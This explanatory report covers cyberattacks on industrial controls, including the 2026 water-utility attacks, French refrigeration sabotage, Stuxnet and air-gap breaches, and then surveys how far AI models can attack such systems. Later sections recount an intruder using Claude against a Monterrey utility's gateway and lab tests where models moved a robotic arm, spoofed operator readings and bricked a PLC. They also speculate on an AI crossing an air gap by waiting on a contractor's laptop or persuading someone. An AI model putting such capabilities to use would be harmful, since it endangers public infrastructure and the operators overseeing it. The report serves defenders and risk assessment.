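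When water pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities tell customers to boil their water. In Clayton County, Georgia, the water authority issued a boil-water notice after a pumping station failed early on 27 July. Its spokesperson told CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, that unauthorised activity on the network "may have" caused the failure. Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns* treats the cause as established and mentions a notice that affected hundreds of thousands of customers. CISA (2026) confirms that the wave of attacks led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, but does not specify how long the manual operation lasted. Officials reported no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, a university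 research centre.

The size of the wave is uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) includes a table from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that lists 51 attacks in five states, 36 of them in Minnesota. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that by late August CISA put the number of exposed water systems targeted in July at more than 100, though a targeted system did not necessarily suffer any physical effect. The attackers' identity is also uncertain. The FBI and EPA named no country. CyberAv3ngers and APT Iran claimed responsibility, but hackers sometimes exaggerate, and the FBI lists APT Iran as an alias of CyberAv3ngers.

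### A British power plant and French refrigerators

Also in July 2026, a British gas-turbine plant was offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) attributes both the duration and the suspected Iranian link to *The Telegraph*'s sources. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the wider energy system was never at risk. The government has not named the plant or explained how the attackers stopped it, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack damaged a machine or engineers spent the four days checking and rebuilding computers.

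Nobody lost power, because the rest of the grid could easily replace the missing supply. Business Today's *Landmark hit* quotes a government source who described the site as "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, intruders took over refrigeration controls in French supermarkets and switched on defrosting, which normally runs for short periods to remove ice. Some settings reportedly reached 50 °C. *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* (Agence France-Presse in Tahiti Infos, 2026) gives the chains' own counts of affected shops: at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops, just under 100 in the Coopérative U network, 80 Carrefour supermarkets, about 30 Monoprix branches and several E.Leclerc shops. The shops had to throw the affected food away. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation,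 which also covers equipment that had started to catch fire. *Cyberattaque sur les systèmes frigorifiques* (Journal de l'Économie, 2026) puts the loss at €50,000 for one shop and €220,000 for another.

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, confirmed in a statement carried by Global Security Mag's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026) that attackers had compromised remote controllers from more than one manufacturer. Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of them, said most of the affected units were old products that no longer received updates. Journal de l'Économie attributes the breach to a flaw that Danfoss had already fixed in newer software. However, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une cyberattaque contre les systèmes frigorifiques paralyse des centaines de supermarchés français* (2026) found no public evidence that this flaw was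 the cause, and investigators had yet to determine who the attackers were or how they got in. ANSSI's director later said that basic protections had been inadequate.

Recovery required more than restoring refrigeration. Official advice, summarised in menow.fr's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (2026), was to take the controllers off the public internet and check their defrosting schedules before returning them to service. Resetting a controller can remove an intruder's changes but still leave the device open to another intrusion.

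### Did AI take part?

Nobody has publicly attributed the American water attacks or the British shutdown to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. It is unclear whether AI was used in the French attack, since investigators had not identified the method. The older attacks on Ukraine and the Saudi plant happened before language models could have helped much.

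AI does appear to have been used to prepare for attacks, though. In August 2026, NSA, CISA and other agencies reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to study and test American industrial controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt operations later, and wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to produce working tools of this kind.

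On 30 November CISA said it had dealt with numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents, some at critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency's view that attackers use the same methods with these tools but work faster and against more targets. CISA did not give a number or say that any of these incidents reached machinery. The public evidence therefore links AI to searching, tool-building and intrusion, but not yet to a known physical effect. Attackers may have used AI in July without leaving any sign of it.

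### Why access rarely causes lasting damage

For a long time, the variety of the world's industrial plants protected them. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters in November 2026 that until about 2021 infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physically destructive attack separately. A substation in Washington, for example, used different equipment and communication methods from one in Tokyo (HeadTopics, *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, 2026).

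That protection is weaker for small sites that buy the same few products. CTIIC blames the small number of vendors, easily available product configurations and similarities in how water utilities work. The FBI and EPA add that outside contractors often set up many customers' networks alike, so an attacker who gets into one may get into the others. The French attack shows the danger of such similar systems, as one trick repeated overnight ruined food in about 500 shops.

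Even identical attacks had different results. The FBI and EPA found that the harm in July depended on whether a PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could run it by hand. Attackers can disrupt many sites at once more easily when the sites use the same equipment, but they can't predict the effect at each site from that alone.

The knowledge an attacker needs to do damage varies greatly. The Triton attackers probably needed months of specialised work and still failed, whereas it is common knowledge that warming a freezer spoils the food in it. Refrigeration was an easy target because the equipment already had a function that did harm if it ran for too long. In a chemical plant, a similarly simple command would more often hit a limit or set off an alarm. The Iranian-affiliated attackers, however, copied programs from PLCs before changing them,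 and these programs contain a good deal of information about the processes they control. An AI model that could interpret them quickly would make this knowledge easier to obtain, though much about a site is not in its programs.

Safety systems have a mixed record. In Saudi Arabia, attackers got into the safety system, and it shut the plant down because they made a mistake. In Texas, the alarms failed along with the pumps, and in 2026 attackers disabled shutdown functions that were part of the PLC's own program. These cases support the advice to keep safety systems separate, but they are much weaker evidence of how well a separate system would work against an attacker who had planned around it, because hardly any known attacker has got that far.

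Growing remote access weakens all of these protections because it lets more outsiders reach the equipment. CISA warned in July that the attackers were reaching controllers through cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed, sometimes without recording them. Even a utility with careful security could therefore have an entry point it did not know about. Hammer says companies accept the risk because remote access spares staff long drives and lets two people run a plant that used to need six.

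### How long can people run a plant by hand?

Those two people must also take over when the controls fail. Manual operation worked in Ukraine and Aliquippa, and it limited the damage at many water utilities in July 2026. But the Ukrainian distributors had crews to send, and Aliquippa had only one pumping station to look after. If attackers lock a small utility out of ten sites at once, two workers cannot staff them all, especially day and night. The utility also cannot easily borrow staff from the next town if the same attack has hit that town too, as happened across Minnesota.

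The best available figure on manual operation comes from a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists. Only 15% of respondents said that their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, a 2026 article from The IT Nerd, takes the figure from a report by an industry coalition that wants more money for industrial security. Some of the other 85% could presumably keep going at reduced output, and the survey records respondents' beliefs about their organisation rather than the results of an exercise. Still, if most organisations doubt that they could fully sustain manual operation into a third day, it is better suited to a short emergency than to a long campaign of attacks.

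Most of the known disruptions ended well within 48 hours. Power returned in Ukraine within six hours, and the Minnesota treatment plant was running again after a few hours. The British plant was off for four days, but other power stations supplied its customers in the meantime. A water utility that shuts down can supply its customers only until its storage tanks are empty.

Manual operation also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. The French intruders struck at night, and staff didn't find the spoiled food until morning, too late to save it by adjusting the refrigeration by hand.

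Operators sometimes shut down a process because they can no longer monitor it. In February 2020, ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, spread from an American gas company's office network to the screens its staff used for monitoring. According to Hammer, it never touched the PLCs and the company never lost control, yet the company shut the pipeline down for about two days. This was probably the safe decision, but it shows that an attacker can interrupt a service without understanding it or sending commands to its machines.

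The FBI and EPA urge utilities to practise manual operation and test their backups, but Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, notes that many operators lack staff and money. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the standard advice is good but came 15 or 20 years late, and that isolating some old systems from the rest of the network would cause serious operational problems.

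### What the record leaves out

These conclusions rest on attacks that somebody noticed, understood and made public. Small sites may have no duty to report attacks. The British plant, for example, was far below the size at which a generator must notify the government. Staff can also mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. When the Saudi plant shut down in June 2017, engineers blamed an equipment problem and restarted the plant. A second shutdown two months later exposed the attack.

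States could carry out stronger attacks than those on record. As Stuxnet showed, they can build far more precise tools than the ones used against water companies. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruption in a crisis. A state with this kind of access has good reasons not to use it in peacetime, since an attack would reveal its methods, let defenders close the way in and invite retaliation. The United States may therefore have avoided a long blackout from a cyberattack as much because of other states' restraint as because of good defences.

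Many of the known attackers probably did not want to kill anyone. A group that puts a slogan on a pump's screen or films itself changing settings wants publicity. Even the attackers who locked operators out in July 2026 chose a method more likely to cause confusion than injury. The public record contains far too few attempts at serious physical destruction to estimate a success rate, and those attempts come from a period when attackers needed scarce human experts.

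## How well does an air gap keep an intruder out?

Most of the attacks in the public record came in over a network connection. An air gap stops this kind of attack by removing the connection. Spies have still got into isolated networks many times, usually through a USB drive that somebody plugged in. Stuxnet is the only well-documented case of such an intrusion in which the intruders wanted to damage machinery.

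### What counts as an air gap

If the small water company had a true air gap, no cable, modem or radio link would connect the pump's PLC or the operator's screen to any outside network. *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, a Hindustan Times explainer on military networks, notes that information gets into or out of an air-gapped network only when someone carries it by hand, on a disc or a USB stick. This would be inconvenient for the water company, because the operator could not check the tank from home and software updates would have to arrive on a drive.

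A one-way data link, often called a data diode, is a compromise whose hardware can send data out of the plant but not in. Office staff could see the level in the tank, but nobody could start the pump from the office. The link is still a connection, so the plant is not air-gapped, and an intruder in the office network could use the readings to learn how the plant behaves. Someone also has to carry updates into the plant by hand, as with an air gap.

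Segmentation is weaker because it lets traffic cross in both directions at controlled points, such as the gateway where the Monterrey intruder got stuck. A well-guarded crossing can be very hard to get through, but an intruder can keep trying from anywhere in the world.

People often call a network "air-gapped" when it is only segmented. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, uses the term for the victim's network in Operation Highland, an espionage campaign that the security company Sygnia uncovered inside an infrastructure provider. But according to ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), the intruders started from systems that faced the internet and moved from there to the internal network. A network has no air gap if an intruder can reach it by moving from one computer to the next, so the intruders' stay of almost ten years is evidence about segmentation, not air gaps.

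Owners can also be less sure of their segmentation than they sound. In 2021, ransomware struck the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company said that this network was segmented from its industrial one, but it still shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline for fear that the ransomware would spread. At a congressional hearing in July 2025, the journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on Stuxnet, took the shutdown as a sign that the company did not trust its own segmentation (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026).

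### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The control systems at Iran's Natanz plant had no connection to the internet. They ran thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the uranium useful for reactors and weapons from the rest. Too much gas pressure or the wrong speed can break the tubes. The first of Stuxnet's two main versions, which Zetter dates to late 2007, raised the pressure, and the second, from 2009, changed the speed.

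How Stuxnet got into the Natanz plant is still disputed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought that plant staff had probably carried it in on a removable drive without knowing. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who spent three years analysing the code, argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, whose security was worse than the plant's, and waited for their engineers to bring them into the plant. The first version needed someone to install it or open an infected file. The second could also copy itself between computers on a trusted network, which Langner takes as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct way in.

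Journalists have since reported that there was an agent. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* recounts a 2019 investigation for Yahoo News, which described a mechanic working for the Dutch intelligence service. The reporters believed he was Iranian. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* instead named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, and reported that the virus was probably in a water pump he had installed. NL Times notes that it is unclear whether he knew what he was doing. Langner rejects the pump story, and SystemTek (2024) quotes him as saying that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet."

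The industrial security specialist Dale Peterson (2025) writes that only a few things about Stuxnet are certain even now, including that the United States launched it with some help from Israel. In every account of the delivery, a person carried something into the facility, but the accounts differ on who it was and whether that person knew what they were carrying.

### What Stuxnet took to build, and what it achieved

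Besides getting in, the attackers had to know which controllers the plant used, how its valves and sensors were arranged, and how uranium gas behaves inside a spinning tube. Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that they built a makeshift group of centrifuges of the same design to test the attack. Langner argues that the test rig must have run on real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges react differently. SystemTek, citing the *Volkskrant* investigation, attributes to former CIA director Michael Hayden the claim that development cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. Nobody has published accounts to check this figure against.

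The sabotage stayed hidden for about three years. During an attack, the first version replayed earlier, normal readings to the control room and kept the plant's protection system from reacting. Langner thinks the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own equipment. That explanation was plausible because the centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway.

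For the same reason, the damage is hard to measure. The usual figure of 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who worked from international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, after the number installed had peaked at 8,692. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but did not rule out others, such as a badly made batch. About a tenth of these machines could fail in an ordinary year. Production of enriched uranium rose over the same months, although it stayed far below what the design should have allowed. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers were infected, and that Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges in stock. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed the nuclear programme by two years.

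The attackers had trouble with both versions. The first was fitted so closely to the plant that Langner thinks almost any change there would have made it useless, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges in each group. The second spread far beyond Natanz. Langner estimates that it infected roughly 100,000 computers, whereas Zetter speaks of millions. Langner thinks contractors carried it to their other clients, whose networks then passed it on. It did no physical damage outside Natanz because it acted only where it found its target equipment, but its spread led a small Belarusian antivirus company to discover it in 2010.

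The attackers also had no way to stop the code on the plant's controllers, which had no off switch. They could watch and adjust the campaign through infected computers with internet access until Iran's telecommunications provider blocked those connections in August 2010. After that, the code on the controllers kept running on its own.

### The other breaches on record

American military networks had a similar problem with USB drives, though those intruders were after information. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* excerpts an interview with a former serviceman named Henkel, who had watched pilots plan missions on unclassified computers and carry the data to classified ones, first on CDs and later on USB sticks. Personnel in Afghanistan bought the sticks from local shops, and adversaries began supplying those shops with infected ones. In 2008, a worm called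 Agent.BTZ spread through Defense Department computers after somebody plugged an infected stick into a laptop with access to US Central Command. The worm could collect information and contact outside servers, and a 2016 US government report attributed it to Russian groups.

The best overview is by ESET (2021), a Slovak security company that compared the 17 sets of malicious software then known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 crossed the gap on USB drives and attacked Windows computers. All were built for espionage, and at least one for sabotage as well. ESET attributes every one to the kind of skilled, persistent group that usually works for a state. The attackers ran most of them remotely, through an infected computer on the connected side, but a few seem to have needed an agent on site.

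Later cases fit the pattern. ESET describes a group, GoldenJackal, that targeted the isolated computers of a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and repeatedly attacked a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET found it unusual that one group had built two separate toolsets for isolated networks within five years, since breaking into them takes far more resources than breaking into connected ones. It could not establish how the group first got in, or which country it worked for. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean group that used removable drives to carry commands and stolen data across the gap. This campaign was discovered in December 2025, so the method evidently still works.

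Intruders often got in through a less careful organisation nearby. Trend Micro watched a group called Tropic Trooper move from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. Infecting the contractors at Natanz was much the same idea. Even a loyal insider can bring in an infected drive, which suggests that the head of the Indian Air Force was only half right when he said in November 2026 that outsiders cannot mount a cyberattack on his air-gapped networks and that insiders are the remaining danger.

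This record contains only the intrusions that somebody found, and several of the 17 toolsets had been in use for years before anyone noticed. ESET admits that it has a blind spot, because security companies discover new threats from data that customers' computers send them, and isolated computers send nothing. The record also leaves out the spies and saboteurs who gave up when they saw an air gap and chose an easier target. Nobody knows how many there were, although deterring them is probably most of the good an air gap does.

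### Signals that leak across the gap

A computer without a network connection still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and these can carry information. The US military learned this in 1943, when a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an instrument across the room jumped whenever a cipher machine scrambled a letter. Engineers then listened to the unmodified machines in a working army cipher centre from about 80 feet away. According to Hindustan Times, they recovered around three-quarters of the centre's messages within hours.

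In most recent laboratory work, by contrast, researchers first put a program on the isolated computer that sends signals on purpose. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) describes how a team at Shandong University in China turned a video cable into a faint radio transmitter. Its peak speed was 8.1 megabits per second, much faster than earlier methods of this kind. At that rate, a gigabyte would take about 17 minutes to send. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reports another method, from October 2026, that works through changes in the power supplied to USB devices.

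These experiments show that a receiver can read signals from an isolated computer that has already been compromised, but not how an intruder would compromise it. TrojPix also needs a receiver nearby, and shielding or a fibre-optic video cable can defeat the attack. ESET knew of alleged uses of covert signals in real attacks but found no case that anyone had publicly analysed and confirmed. It advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

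Such leaks matter less for physical harm than for espionage, because a saboteur needs to get commands into the system, while a spy only needs to get data out. A saboteur could still use a leak to learn whether the last command had worked, which an air gap would otherwise hide.

### What an intruder loses behind the gap

An intruder with a live connection can watch the equipment, decide what to do and send commands. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 worked this way, seeing what happened after each command before sending the next. If the equipment is behind an air gap, the intruder has to write software that can do all of this on its own before anyone carries it in. The software also has to work under whatever conditions exist on the other side.

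Malware can operate inside an air-gapped network without anyone directing it, as Stuxnet showed. Zetter told Congress that the software used against Kyiv's grid in 2016 could also open circuit breakers without direction. But that network was not air-gapped, so the case is weak evidence of how well such software would work when completely cut off.

Most of the known tools for isolated networks are much simpler. About half of those in ESET's review could only send information out. Their makers couldn't update them or give them new orders, so they did a few fixed jobs, usually searching for and copying files. The two-way tools mostly accepted a handful of commands, which travelled slowly. In the 2019 GoldenJackal attack, a drive had to go from a connected computer to an isolated one, return with a description of what was there, and then make the trip again with programs to run. The attackers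 had to wait for an employee to carry it in the normal course of work. Such delays are a bigger problem for sabotage than for spying, because by the time an order arrives, a tank may be full or an engineer may have changed the settings.

So an air gap still protects a plant after an intruder gets in. It protects less against an attacker who already knows the plant well and wants to do something simple. The French supermarket attackers, for example, needed very little feedback to spoil food. Software that only stopped every pump it found would not need much either.

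Isolation also hinders defenders. In Operation Highland, most of the affected systems had no internet access, and SecurityBrief UK reports that the response team therefore could not download clean replacement software directly. The team built a laboratory to rehearse the recovery and matched the replacement parts to each server. That network was only segmented, and the work would presumably be slower on a truly air-gapped one. Langner scorns people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps, antivirus software and updates, because in his view they had not understood how the attack worked. ESET said in a separate statement that an air gap provides extra protection but is no "silver bullet", which seems more reasonable. Stuxnet may have cost over a billion dollars and achieved a two-year delay, so its success is a weak reason to connect the plant to the internet.

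### What AI could change

Ordinary malicious software can handle only the situations its author thought of. An AI model inside the isolated network might read the manuals and control programs stored there, work out what the equipment does, and choose an action, so it would need much less help from outside. It might also detect and adjust for a change in the number of centrifuges, which could have defeated the first version of Stuxnet.

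This is inference, because none of the breaches described here involved a model that made decisions behind an air gap. Claude did recognise the gateway in Monterrey, but it was running on data-centre computers and an intruder was directing it over a live connection. An isolated model would also have nowhere to practise. Stuxnet's makers could break test centrifuges in private, but the model's first experiment would be on the real plant, where a mistake might trip the safety system and alert the staff, as happened in Saudi Arabia.

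An AI intruder would also need a computer to run on. The most capable models currently need racks of specialised chips, and a PLC has far too little memory. An ordinary office PC of the kind found in many control rooms can run a small model, but slowly, and an engineer might notice that the machine had slowed down. Whether a small model could sabotage a particular plant is untested, and the answer may change as small models improve. If the plant's owner installs a powerful AI server inside the protected network for maintenance or planning, the intruder could try to use that instead.

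An attacker may find it easier to keep the AI outside and use it to help write ordinary software that someone then carries in. The isolated equipment would then need no extra computing power. Muncaster argues that AI is reducing the time and expertise needed for intrusions like Operation Highland. This is a forecast, though the AI-generated scripts that attackers ran against American controllers in 2026 are some evidence for it. Those controllers were reachable over a network, whereas an isolated plant would present further obstacles. AI could shorten the programming a good deal, but the attacker would still need to find out what was inside the plant, get the software in and perhaps build a test rig, which might require materials such as uranium gas that AI would not make easier to buy.

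A plant's owners may weaken its isolation themselves. An AI assistant that runs in the cloud needs a connection, so a plant that adopts one no longer has an air gap, even if its documents still describe one. An assistant on local computers still needs new models, manuals and updates, and each delivery could bring in something harmful. Thapa and colleagues list these supply routes among the ways into infrastructure that uses AI. They also warn about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, such as a public chatbot used to troubleshoot a fault. An employee who does this may be sending details of the plant to an outside company. Their paper is a framework drawn from existing literature, and it does not measure how often any of this happens. They recommend giving AI systems narrow permissions, keeping them behind isolation boundaries and requiring human approval for important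 actions.

An AI acting without human direction would have the added problem that it cannot carry a USB stick. It might persuade or pay someone to do it, but it might not need to. Several of the tools ESET studied sat on a connected computer until an unsuspecting employee plugged in a drive, and an AI that had broken into a contractor's laptop could wait in the same way. This too is inference, though every step except the AI's part has happened before.

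A copy of the AI that crossed the air gap would be cut off from any other copies, from the computers it had been using outside, and from its developer. Stuxnet's attackers could predict what their software would do after they lost contact, because they had written and tested every instruction. Nobody could be nearly as confident about a model that made its own decisions. Only people on site could stop it, and they would first have to realise it was there.

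## How far can AI systems get into industrial controls today?

In laboratory tests, AI models have broken into simulated plants, taken control of real programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and moved a robotic arm. In known attacks outside the laboratory, AI has helped people break in and prepare, but nobody has publicly linked it to a physical effect. All of these cases involve connected equipment. The connection lets the model run on powerful computers elsewhere and receive the result of each command, and an air gap would prevent both.

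An attack on machinery has four stages. The first is planning, in which the attacker works out which steps would produce the intended effect. The second is entry, which means getting into the network that holds the controls. The third is control, which the attacker has once the equipment accepts commands that change what it does. The fourth is damage, meaning physical harm that remains after the commands stop. Researchers have mostly tested these stages separately, so a model that does well at one may never have been tested on the next.

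### Planning an attack

The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning alone. Sabin reports that its researchers gave the models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan. Three of the models produced a successful plan about 90% of the time.

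The other results are strange. Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download) succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. Perhaps the frontier models refused some of the requests, or worked poorly with the test's software, which Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas described as relatively simple. Outsiders cannot check either explanation, because Frenos did not name the models.

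The models also started with information that a real attacker would have to collect, and they did not carry out the plan they produced. A plan that looks complete can still fail at the first login, as the intruder's did in Monterrey.

### From the office network to the controls

The Monterrey case is the best-documented real attempt to use AI to break into industrial controls. The utility was one of several Mexican government bodies that an unknown intruder attacked between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material in late February and asked Dragos to help analyse the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them AI-written programs.

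The intruder used Claude for most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data and write it up in Spanish. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring the network and kept revising it when parts failed. Within two days it also turned a basic system for directing hijacked computers into one of professional quality. When it found the gateway that led towards the industrial controls, it read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords. Logging in required only a password, but none of the ones Claude tried worked, so the attempt failed.

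A single failure is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured this more systematically on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack and defence skills. The attack on its industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and the best run completed three.

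In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model with much stronger hacking skills. It did not finish Cooling Tower either, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT part of the range, so the result doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

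The first success came in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model reached the industrial part of Cooling Tower because it had become better at hacking office networks.

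Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But one success is enough to show that a model can complete the whole sequence, and an attacker who goes unnoticed can try again.

Later tests on the corporate range give some idea of how widely these skills have spread. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the range once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

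The consultancy Booz Allen built something closer to a working factory in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. According to Help Net Security, the setup has hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in the layered network zones that real plants use. The testers told the models where the network's boundaries lay but gave them no engineering documents or industrial guidance. In results published in October 2026, the models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives.

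One model began acting in the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the perimeter. Help Net Security gives the time for only this run, which may have been the fastest, and does not report how often the models failed. Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often switched methods or found another route.

### Operating the equipment

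Booz Allen's rules required the models to pause for a person's approval before any physical action. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. Because of the required pause, the test did not measure how long an unsupervised attack would take. The pause is a weaker reason to doubt the model's skill, since a person can approve a step without helping with it.

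One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. However, a model discovered that one server had open connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. It recognised that it could send them commands while showing operators false readings. Stuxnet hid its sabotage by doing both, whereas the laboratory model only recognised that this was possible.

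An AI model's ability to control industrial equipment depends partly on its tools. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks from a modern electricity substation. Sixty tasks required interpreting configuration files or recorded network traffic, which most of the models did well. The other 21 required interacting with live software that imitated substation equipment, for example to open a circuit breaker. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 60% on these live tasks with general-purpose tools and 98% with tools that the researchers had built for substations. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 improved even more, from 26% to 82%.

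This makes the models' weakness on live systems less reassuring, because once somebody has built good tools, a less capable model can use them too. But the researchers chose the goals, and the models did not have to break into the substation first.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test of control. It connected four real PLCs from different manufacturers to four simulated industrial processes, so that a command to the PLC changed the simulated tank or heater and the PLC then received new readings. Each AI agent got the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some readings, but not the PLC's program or a list showing which stored value controlled which pump or valve. It had to find these things out within an hour and 100 actions.

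Five models each tried every combination of PLC and process three times, which makes 240 runs. The researchers counted how many runs reached each point:

- 191 found the service through which the PLC communicates;
- 142 read data from the PLC;
- 141 changed a value in it;
- 137 changed a value that affects the physical process;
- 115 kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds;
- 75 kept it in the intended hazardous state for 30 seconds.

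GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 38 of its 48 runs, which is about half of all the successes. The other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15 runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the sixteen combinations of PLC and process, but in all three runs for only nine of them.

In 98 of the runs, the model failed to read anything from the PLC, and 96 of those runs involved only two of the four devices. When the researchers put all four processes behind one common interface, the model got as far as changing a relevant value in all 60 further runs. The variety of industrial equipment therefore still slows AI down, as it has slowed human attackers, but standardising the equipment removes this protection.

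In another 62 runs, the model could change the process but could not bring it to the hazardous state and keep it there. In the simplest task, which resembled the water company's tank on the hill, models that could change a relevant value kept the tank too full in 25 of 34 runs. In a task with four interconnected tanks, where the goal was to overfill one while keeping another at a moderate level, they succeeded in 11 of 33 runs.

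Assante and Lee considered this need to understand the process a major obstacle, but it rarely stopped GPT-5.5, which reached the hazardous state in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. The other models had more trouble, but when Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more detailed readings in 90 matched runs, successes rose from 38 to 57. An intruder who can see a plant's monitoring data may therefore learn much of what they need to misuse its controls.

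The hazardous states were mild, though. In the single-tank task, the model had to keep the level above 85%, while the PLC's protection acted only at 90%, so the model could succeed without the tank overflowing. The researchers had also confirmed beforehand that each goal was reachable. The protections they describe were part of the control program, so the experiment does not show how a model would handle a separate safety system such as the float switch.

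### Breaking the equipment

None of these laboratory studies set out to destroy a machine. The only lasting damage reported in any of them was an accident.

In September 2026, the security company Forescout tried to use Claude to adapt a working attack from one model of programmable logic controller (PLC) to a similar one. This kind of break-in is harder than sending commands that the device normally accepts. Besides the working attack, the researchers had a copy of the second PLC's internal software and the device itself on a bench. Even so, they had to steer Claude away from dead ends, help it interpret the software, and switch to a more capable Claude model.

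Claude eventually got its own code to run on the PLC. The final stage took about eight and a half hours of computing sessions over several days and cost $536. Once the method worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two small demonstration programs that made the PLC send signals over the network. The researchers then asked it to extend the attack, and one of its trials permanently disabled the PLC.

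Forescout acknowledges that without AI, the same researcher might have done the first part faster, more cheaply and without losing the device. Losing the device would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden or keep control, but perhaps not for one who only wanted to disable the PLC. Even that attacker would not have known what the connected equipment would do next.

Forescout considers the more immediate risk to be an AI that has permission to work on physical equipment and takes a wrong action, without any break-in or hostile aim. This is the industrial counterpart of the Kiro outage at Amazon. A damaged PLC is harder to restore than a deleted cloud environment, because somebody has to bring a replacement.

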